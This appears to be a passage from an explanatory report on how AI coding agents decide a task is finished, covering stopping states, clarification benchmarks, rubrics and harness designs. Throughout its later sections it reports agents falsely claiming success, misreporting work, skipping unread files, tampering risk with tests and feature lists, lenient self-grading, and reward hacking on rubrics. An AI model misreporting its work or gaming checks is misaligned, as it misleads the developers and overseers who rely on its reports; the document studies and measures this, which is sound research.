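| Impossible | The request covers reports that the company has permanently deleted | The developer changes the request |
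| Stalled | Five attempts left the same test failing | Someone tries another approach |
| Out of budget | The agent hit its step limit before adding the button | Someone decides whether to extend the limit |
| Error | The check crashed before giving a result | Someone repairs the check and reruns it |

Separate names are useful because each calls for a different response, as the last column shows. If the agent reported only "not finished", the developer would not know whether to answer a question, grant access or abandon the request.

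Practitioners partly follow this advice. Macedo read the 50 entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of instructions for running coding agents unattended, and found that 74% include an explicit stopping condition. People who publish their instructions probably write them more carefully than most, so the share may be lower among instructions used privately.

An agent must never count an error or an exhausted budget as success. This mistake is much older than language models, and it is easy to make because software often infers success from the absence of a reported failure. Broadcom's *How Job Management Manager Reports a Completed Job* describes a system that gives a whole job the status of its last command. In Broadcom's example, a job tries to copy a file and, if the copy fails, jumps to a command that prints "file copy failed!". That command runs successfully, so the system reports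 that the job succeeded.

An agent's harness can make the same mistake. For example, if the script that checks the CSV export crashes while signing in, a harness that only searches the script's output for the word "failed" will find nothing and mark the export as complete. It is safer to mark the task complete only if the check runs to the end and reports a pass. Ordinary test software already separates failed tests, which are evidence against the product, from crashed tests, which aren't evidence either way. Ubuntu's *Checkbox job status* distinguishes skipped, failed and crashed jobs. An automated job fails when it returns an error code, and it crashes when, for example, the operating system kills it for using too much memory.

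When a user has set a goal in Claude Code, its response to an error depends on whether only the user can fix the problem. It cancels the goal if the user's credit balance is exhausted or the model is unavailable, since only the user can fix these. If the server is overloaded or the connection drops, it keeps the goal and retries up to three times before pausing. It records the goal as achieved only after a verdict that the condition holds.

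OpenAI's design also separates reaching a budget limit from completing a goal. An agent that reaches its limit should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. The model can mark a goal complete when the evidence supports it, but only the user or the system can pause the goal or mark it as limited by budget.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Some tasks are infeasible, meaning that the reachability indicator R is 0 before the agent takes its first action. The company may have deleted the necessary data, or the request may contradict itself, for example by demanding that every user can export every report and that nobody sees a report they have no right to open. The agent should end by saying that the task is infeasible and explaining why.

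For a set of tasks that may include infeasible ones, an evaluator therefore needs two ways for an agent to be right:

- if the goal is reachable, the agent meets the condition;
- if the goal is not reachable, the agent reports this and stops.

A score that rewards only completing the task gives zero to an honest report that the task is impossible, a false claim of success, and a run that uses its whole budget without finishing. Training on such a score would give the agent no reason to prefer the honest report.

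Impossibility is harder to prove than success. One inspection of the final state can show that an export works, but showing that no export is possible requires ruling out every sequence of actions that might produce one. Sometimes a short argument does this, as with the contradictory request. More often, the only evidence is that the agent's own attempts have failed. An agent that can end any run by declaring the task impossible may also do so when the task is only difficult, which would be a premature stop.

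OpenAI's rule for stopping when blocked requires the agent to show only that no defensible path remains "under the current limits", which is a weaker claim and easier to support. Its latency example requires the agent to list the paths it attempted, the evidence it gathered, the obstacle, and the input it needs next. If an agent writes that it could not find the archived reports in the main database, a developer who knows of a backup can restart the run.

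### Anthropic's feature list

When a task is too large for one session, the success condition has to be stored outside the agent's memory. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes keeping it in a file. Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many sessions, could not build a production-quality web application from a short instruction such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Each session began with no memory of the previous one. Early on, the agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see the progress already made, and declare the whole job done.

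Anthropic used the feature list to address both problems, especially the agent declaring victory too early. In the first session, an "initializer" agent expands the user's request into a detailed list of features. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature, and a `passes` field that starts as false. For example, the steps for the button that opens a new chat are to go to the main screen, click the button, and verify that a new conversation appears with the welcome screen and an entry in the sidebar.

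Every later session reads the list, chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it. The agent may edit the file only by changing the value of `passes`. Anthropic reinforced this with a strongly worded instruction that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, because it could lead to missing or faulty features. The project is finished when every entry passes:

finished = passes₁ and passes₂ and … and passesₙ

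Because every entry starts as failing, the agent can't mistake partial progress for completion as long as it reads the list. An agent that finds 60 working features also finds 140 entries still marked false. The limit on editing also stops the agent from reaching a false finish by shortening the list or making the tests easier.

This protection works only if the agent obeys the rule. Anthropic's engineers stored the list in JSON because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. Prabaker and Wilson point out that JSON does not itself prevent destructive edits. A harness could enforce the rule by comparing the file before and after each session and rejecting any change outside the `passes` fields.

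Even with a feature list, the agent that built a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without proper testing. It would run small tests or send requests to the server, but fail to notice that the feature did not work for a user. Results were much better when the engineers gave Claude tools for operating a browser and told it to test as a person would. However, Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through these tools, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic reports these improvements from internal experiments and gives no measured comparison of runs with and without the list.

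A long list written at the start also fixes decisions before anyone has tried them. Prabaker and Wilson report that the initializer could list hundreds of features, forcing later sessions to implement its design mistakes. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, their team could stop assigning one feature at a time, and the model still built coherently for two hours.

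## Success conditions for open-ended requests

Suppose the developer's next request is "make the site look good". The agent can change the fonts, colours and layout, but the request does not define when the work is finished. "Research this market" has the same problem, since the agent can always look up one more competitor.

A request can be open because the user left something out, such as who visits the site. Once the agent knows that, it may be able to write an ordinary success condition. Other requests stay open however much the agent knows. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls such problems "wicked" and argues that nobody can describe them definitively. The paper is about social policy, but the market report, like a wicked problem, has no stopping rule. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems*, people stop working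 on wicked problems when resources run out or the result seems "good enough".

When a request is open-ended, an agent can ask the user what they want, infer the missing requirements, write success criteria before it starts, or set a threshold for a good enough result. Asking and inferring help when information is missing. Criteria and thresholds can also give the agent a stopping point when no further information would determine whether the task is finished.

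### Asking the user

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask for clarification. They took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and rewrote each so that its goal, its context (the inputs and sources to use) or its constraints were ambiguous or missing. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it has to produce a suitable summary, and in the version with no goal, it is given the file's name but not told what to produce.

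Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent did the intended work and respected the original constraints, even if the request no longer stated them.

| What the request lacked | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – | – |
| Clear goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
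| Any goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Key context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Clear constraints | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Any stated constraints | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

The gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not. Let F be the average success of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. The estimated result with an answer is then

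J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

and the gain is the average of J_clar − J. This assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Real answers would often achieve less.

Agents rarely asked about constraints. When the request stated none, agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs and broke a hidden restriction in every one of those. An agent with no hint that a rule exists has little reason to ask about it, so these failures are partly due to the request. Agents asked more often in one harness, NullClaw (26.6% of underspecified runs), than in the other three (8.5% to 10.7%).

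In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when someone answers their questions. They removed one or two details from each task and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts, and the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 78%. On 100 software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve. Most of these agents asked more often than those in AM-Bench, perhaps because they had a tool made for asking, though the models and tasks also differed.

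Both studies suggest that agents notice a missing detail more easily than a vague one. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. "Make the site look good" is similarly vague, and an agent may read it as a complete instruction.

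Questions also interrupt the user and delay the work. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and gained about two-thirds as much (16.7 points).

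In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users of different ages and levels of expertise, who restated 74 web tasks in their own words. The average share of requirements that agents met fell from 68.9% to 44.1% on the restated tasks. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its score on these requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

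The likely reason is that missing information caused only a minority of the losses. Among the cases that scored below the original request, 17.1% lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong, which a question at the start would not necessarily prevent. Also, only 24% of the 609 questions agents asked in the main experiment concerned an omitted requirement. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, removed details likely to decide the outcome, and their simulated user answered questions only about those details.

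A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied software bug reports, where removing information cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. A person who reports a bug can usually say which URL appeared in the error message, but not what the internal state of a cache was. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. The agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs whether the questions came from this model or from GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

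Models can also learn when to ask for clarification. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell underspecified instructions from complete ones. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague or complete.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined real use of Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. When the agent stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Offering a choice suits the site request because a developer who can't describe a good design can still choose between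 two mock-ups.

### Inferring the missing requirements

An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, and some guesses are safer than others. To build their tasks, Pu and colleagues had a language model score each detail of a request from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether the agent could work it out from context). They then ranked the details:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

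They used this ranking to choose which details to remove, but an agent could use it to choose what to ask about. The company's colours may be critical to the redesign, but the agent can find them in the existing pages, so their guessability is 1 and their priority is 0. If nothing in the files shows whether the site is for accountants or for children, the intended audience has a priority of 1. But the agent has to notice that a detail is missing before it can score it.

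Pu and colleagues also tested directly whether agents can guess missing details, by running them several times on 233 altered versions of office tasks. The agents reliably inferred the missing detail and succeeded in 15 versions, had mixed results in 54, and failed every attempt in 146. The researchers had favoured details that were important and hard to guess, so agents can probably infer more of what users usually leave out.

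The remaining 18 versions had become different, self-contained tasks. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a valid request for all users. The agent can carry it out perfectly without any sign that it has the wrong task.

Agents were better at inferring background facts than unstated rules. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of the tool-use tasks that lacked background context, and being able to ask questions did not improve that rate. It succeeded on 36.7% of the tool-use tasks that lacked a constraint, and asking questions raised that rate by 40.8 percentage points.

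Knowing more about the user does not necessarily help an agent complete a task. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a profile of each simulated user, with details such as age, income and expertise. Completion fell by 2.7 percentage points on tasks that involved finding information. It rose by 2.8 points on tasks that involved taking actions, but that rise was within the margin of error.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

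In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness in which agents turn a short request into criteria and then work until they meet them. An Anthropic engineer developed it first for web design, with one agent generating pages and another evaluating them. Both agents received four criteria:

- **Design quality:** the colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and default components. Purple gradients over white cards, a familiar sign of AI-generated design, fail this criterion.
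- **Craft:** the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** users can understand the page and complete their tasks without guessing.

The engineer gave design quality and originality more weight, because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The engineer also included examples with detailed scores in the prompt to align the evaluator with the engineer's taste. The evaluator operated each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique, which the generator used for its next version. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

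For complete applications, the engineer added a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner was instructed to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, which could lock in early mistakes, as the feature list could. One request was for a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (small images used in a game), behaviours for characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner turned this sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints, or stages of work. It added sound effects, an AI level designer and shareable links, which the request had not mentioned.

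Because the specification was deliberately general, the generator and evaluator negotiated a contract before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. The generator started writing code only after they agreed. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria.

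After each sprint, the evaluator used the application as a person would and tested it against the contract. It also graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each of which had a hard threshold. If s₁ to s₄ are the grades and k₁ to k₄ the thresholds, the sprint could pass only if

s₁ ≥ k₁ and s₂ ≥ k₂ and s₃ ≥ k₃ and s₄ ≥ k₄.

For example, if each criterion had a threshold of 6 out of 10, work graded 9, 9, 9 and 3 would fail even though its average is 7.5. The generator would then receive feedback on the failing criterion and try again.

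The engineer also gave the game-maker request to a single agent. Both setups used Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although the character could overlap with platforms and a high wall blocked one level. This was one comparison on one request, so it can't separate the effect of the contracts from the effects of the planner, the evaluator and the extra spending.

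The engineer reported that in early runs the evaluator found real faults, decided they were minor after all, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its prompt, and repeated this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in less accessible features.

In the design experiments, later versions tended to score higher, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs in unexpected ways, such as when the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed them towards a similar look. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were better than designs made without criteria, so the criteria served as instructions as well as a test.

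Claude Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into single features, so the engineer removed the sprints and the contract before each one, and had the evaluator check the work at the end instead. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it remained useful on harder ones. It could not hear the music application's output, but it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. The engineer also kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

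### Accepting a result that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon gave the idea of stopping at "good enough" its standard form. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that the classical theory of choice demands too much of people because it requires them to know the consequences of every option and rank them all. He described someone selling a house who receives offers one at a time and must answer each before seeing the next. A seller who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable takes the first offer of at least that much, even though a later buyer might have paid more.

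Simon called this satisficing. By the definition in his Nobel lecture (1978), a decision-maker satisfices by forming an aspiration about how good an alternative they should find, then ending the search when they find one that meets it.

Simon explained the threshold in two ways. In economic terms, it is the price at which the seller would be equally content to sell or keep the house. In psychological terms, it is an aspiration level that rises when the seller finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they prove scarce. A seller who knew the cost of waiting and the likely value of further offers could calculate the best threshold, but Simon argued that people usually don't know these things.

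For the site, the threshold could depend on how much business the site brings in, how good the agent's early versions were, and how much another round of revision would cost. For the market report, the threshold could be a profile of each of the five largest competitors, with two independent sources for each competitor's prices.

An agent that can lower its own aspiration level could finish any hard task by doing so, so it is safer for the user to decide when to lower it. Simon also described responding to a failed search by looking for new kinds of options. The design harness allowed for this by telling the generator to try an entirely different style if its scores were not improving.

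Simon also considered choices with several qualities that have no common unit, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige. He proposed that an option is satisfactory if every quality reaches its own minimum, which is the same rule as Anthropic's hard thresholds.

A satisficing agent, which stops at the first good-enough result, can miss a much better one. When an engineer asked for a website for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was polished and roughly what the engineer had expected, so a satisficing agent could have stopped there. In the tenth round, the generator discarded that version and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms. The engineer had not seen a creative leap like this when a model made only one attempt. But further rounds can also make a design worse, and an agent that always keeps working in case the next round brings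 a leap may never stop. If the harness saves each version, the user can choose an earlier one.

### When criteria replace the user's purpose

One objection to giving an agent a written rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, is that the agent then works towards the rubric, which is only a proxy for what the user wants. Suppose a developer asks for a better-looking site so that customers will trust the company. The rubric might cover originality, spacing and contrast, and the agent could meet all three criteria with a site that customers find strange.

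Research on training supports this objection. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to score well on rubrics. Strong judge models rated its answers above the original model's when using the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original model's answers when comparing overall quality without it. A model can gain points on the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric leaves out, such as factual precision and conciseness. A few rounds of revision optimize for a rubric less than training does, so the effect within a single run may be smaller.

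In PersonaCUABench, when agents met every requirement of a task, simulated users gave the top rating in 84.1% of cases for the original requests, but in only 62.7% for requests in the users' own words. One agent stopped before sending a job offer, as the user wanted, and received five out of five for satisfaction even though it failed the task's check.

Simon's work suggests that people cannot avoid proxies altogether. When they cannot connect a broad goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by narrower goals that they can connect to those actions. But people with the same broad goal may choose different narrower ones. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon found that two officials agreed on the aims of the city's recreation programme but kept disagreeing about its budget. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, while the recreation administrator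 saw it as a place for supervised play. A written rubric at least shows the developer which narrower goals the agent has adopted. Without one, the agent would still judge the site by some standard, but the developer could not inspect it.

How a rubric combines its scores also affects how easily an agent can exploit it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a model rewarded with a weighted sum learns to offset missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In medicine, the trained model's answers covered more of the listed points than the untrained model's but were less appropriate by physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria into dimensions that an answer had to satisfy jointly made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. This supports using hard thresholds instead of averages, although thresholds do not help with requirements missing from the rubric.

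People often discover their requirements for an open-ended request only when they see actual results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift": people need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant whose criteria included blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own rubrics by applying them to writing samples.

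Criteria written before the work starts are therefore likely to need revision, especially if a model wrote them, since machine-written rubrics have their own faults. The user should approve any changes, as with an aspiration level. The agent could redesign one page of the site and show it to the developer alongside the rubric. Once the developer has corrected both, the agent can apply the revised criteria to the remaining pages.

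## When the agent judges its own work

Even a well-written rubric needs someone to apply it, and in many runs the agent that did the work also applies the rubric. For example, an agent builds a CSV export, rereads its own conversation, and writes a closing message saying that the export is ready.

An agent's decision to stop and its announcement of success both depend on the state of the application only through what appears in the conversation. If two runs have the same history but a download works in only one of them, the agent is equally likely to announce success in both.

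A false success can therefore happen when the history contains no evidence of the failure, or when it contains the evidence and the agent reports success anyway. Running more tests helps when evidence is missing, but an agent that has reported success despite one sign of failure may do the same with another.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case of missing evidence. A developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and stated that they would now exist before anything queried them. When the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared, because the routine that the new code called was discarding every database command. The agent had inferred the effect of its edit instead of observing it.

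Yang and colleagues compared 435 agent reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them, though some of these claims were wrong counts or unproven explanations rather than false claims of completion. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. That share could be lower among unchallenged claims, because users may be more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong count.

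### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in two benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program gives each run a reward of 1 if the final state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed.

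Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of word patterns. One set matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if only the completion patterns match, as an honest failure if only the admission patterns match, and as ambiguous otherwise.

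| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The three domains had 616 false successes in total, which is 35.6% of failed runs and 6.2% of all runs.

Word patterns are a rough way to label these runs. "Your request has been escalated" would match a completion pattern, and a message can truthfully report a refund in a run that failed because the agent forgot to change an address. Advani had 200 of the labelled runs checked by hand, and the human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases, so such errors probably do not account for the main result.

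In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, for example by testing the phone. A customer who sees that the connection still fails may prevent a false claim. The gap doesn't depend on how Advani labelled the ambiguous runs, because the telecom share would be only 21% even if all of them were false successes. But this isn't enough to conclude that the customer's access caused the low rate, because telecom also has different tasks, is the only domain in the study where the customer has this access, and had just 15 false successes.

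The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, does not need word patterns because agents working in its simulated apps can end by recording a status of "success" or "fail" in a database. Programmed tests determine the real outcome. The published runs came from four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) in four agent designs. Advani excluded two designs that never recorded "fail", along with runs that recorded no status.

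That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim, and the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The two remaining designs recorded success in the status field 2,014 times, and 71% of those records were false.

The 75.8% figure is not directly comparable with the customer-service figures because it excludes failures without a clear claim. Excluding the ambiguous runs in tau2-bench would raise its overall share from 36% to 45%. The AppWorld models are also several generations old, so their rate is weak evidence about current agents.

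### Whether a second reader can tell

Advani then tested whether another program could pick out the false successes. Each program gives a run a score, and a higher score means that the run is more likely to have failed. A common measure of such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If F is a randomly chosen false success and T a randomly chosen genuine success, then:

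AUROC = P(score(F) > score(T)) + ½ × P(score(F) = score(T))

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that genuine successes tend to get the higher scores. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine successes score 0.6 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

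Advani had five language models judge about 200 customer-service runs, roughly half of which were false successes. He tried five sets of instructions, such as telling the judges to work through a checklist, go turn by turn, or read the run without its closing message.

| Judge | Whole run | Without closing message | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
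| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 |

No judge scored above 0.65. Three of them also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, which the agents had never seen. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.632, so missing task information was not the judges' main problem.

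Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that admitted failure. It is reasonable to believe an agent that says it has failed, but false and genuine successes close in much the same words, so a judge that relies on those words can't easily tell them apart. Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, which fits this account, though with about 200 runs the smaller differences may be due to chance.

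Simple text classifiers did much better on the same question. They count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each. On tasks outside their training data, a classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a simpler linear one reached 0.85.

Because the labels came from words in the closing message, a classifier that uses this message might only be learning the labelling rule. To test this, Advani trained a classifier on everything except the closing message. On a random split of the runs, its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 for a classifier that used only the closing message, so the rest of the run also helps predict the label.

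The classifiers learn how failing runs in one setting tend to read, and they don't check whether the refund exists. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70.

On AppWorld, a classifier that read only the sequence of app commands reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. These scores measure how well each separated false successes from honest failures, and all of those runs had failed. A perfect judge of completion would give every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier had learned to predict which status a failing agent would record, whereas the judges had to say whether the task was complete. The AppWorld figures therefore do not show that judges miss failures.

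Advani also reports that if people review the 10% of customer-service runs with the highest scores, they find 72% of false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. These figures are not directly comparable either, because the published numbers imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. If 45 of 100 runs are false successes, reviewing ten runs can find at most ten of the 45, or 22%. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison. When the top 10% of runs were reviewed, half of those the classifier flagged were false alarms.

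In a more recent test of a language model as a checker, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of its work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a guide to the usual kinds of false claim, these figures rose to 87.0% and 90.9%. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button, and the model caught this only when it had the guide.

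In this task, unlike Advani's, the model compared individual claims with a record and did not have to predict the state of a database. The same researchers wrote the guide and labelled the claims. But the result suggests that a current model can catch many false reports when it is told to check the record.

### Evidence the agent already had

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) allows a false claim of success to be checked against what the agent had seen. It tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as standing dominoes in a row or capturing a chess piece. An attempt ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up or ran into a limit, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate program scored the outcome and did not show the agent its verdict.

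Claude Code declared 82.1% of its failed attempts done, and Codex declared 70.9%. In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in only 15.0% of its failures, but the tasks were different and the benchmark's "done" tool also let agents report failure. In RUIBench, an agent could report failure only by giving up.

Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh conversation, only the task instruction, its hint and the last camera images that the working agent had received. It rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their correct claims, respectively.

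These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved. Across all 30 tasks, the images would probably have exposed a smaller share of the false claims.

So for most false claims on the 23 tasks, the agent already had an image that showed the failure. Sometimes it described part of the problem. In a chess task, Codex had to remove the black king and put the white knight on the king's square. Codex reported that it had disturbed two pawns and that the knight was lying on its side, but still declared the task done. The fresh judge found that the knight was not on the king's square.

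The judge was given a few images and asked directly whether the attempt had succeeded, while the agent had worked through the whole attempt. The same evidence may therefore have had less influence on what the agent wrote, so the agent did not necessarily conclude that it had failed and then hide this.

### Did the agent fail to look again?

One proposed cause of false claims is that agents stop without rechecking. In RUIBench, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without making another observation, and Codex made 92.1% that way. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos 5, where the model skipped verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

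The RUIBench percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Bai and colleagues do not give the matching figures for correct claims, so we can't rule out that Codex ends most attempts without rechecking, whether or not it has succeeded. The harness also sent new images after every reply that moved an arm, so an agent could skip a recheck and still have a current view of the result.

Bai and colleagues also added automatic checks of whether each grasp or placement had worked. In 60 attempts without the checks, the agent failed 16 times and claimed success in 14 of those. When it received the results of the checks, it again failed 16 times and claimed success in 13. When the system also retried failed actions, the agent failed 20 times and claimed success in 15. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the checks solve the problem of false success claims. This may be because each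 check covers only one action, so a robot can pass every check while placing dominoes and still leave a gap in the row.

In OverclaimBench, the benchmark from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents built on 12 models had to review every file in a collection. They left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. The agent could have reported accurately without looking at the work again, by comparing the list of files with the ones it had opened, both of which were in its history.

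The false claims also hid problems from the user. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file.

Rechecking should help an agent that has no evidence of a failure, as in Yang and colleagues' database case. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the results in RUIBench and OverclaimBench, where the agent often had the evidence it needed.

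### Is the agent lenient towards its own work?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks such as approving code changes and rating an agent's actions on a computer. Models often rated the same action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models, and strongest for actions the model had just produced, which are what an agent judges when it writes a closing message.

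Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do so. Telling a model who wrote a transcript may affect its judgment less than having its own actions in the conversation, so this kind of test could underestimate the bias in an agent judging its own work.

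Codex's results in RUIBench are consistent with leniency, because the agent and the fresh judge used the same model and reached different verdicts. But the judge had a much shorter history and was asked a direct question, and either could explain the difference. A cleaner test would give the judge the agent's entire history and vary only whether the work appears to be the judge's own.

Agents can also be lenient when they judge another agent's work. The separate evaluator in Anthropic's web-design harness found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, until an engineer revised its prompt.

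### Does training reward finished-looking answers?

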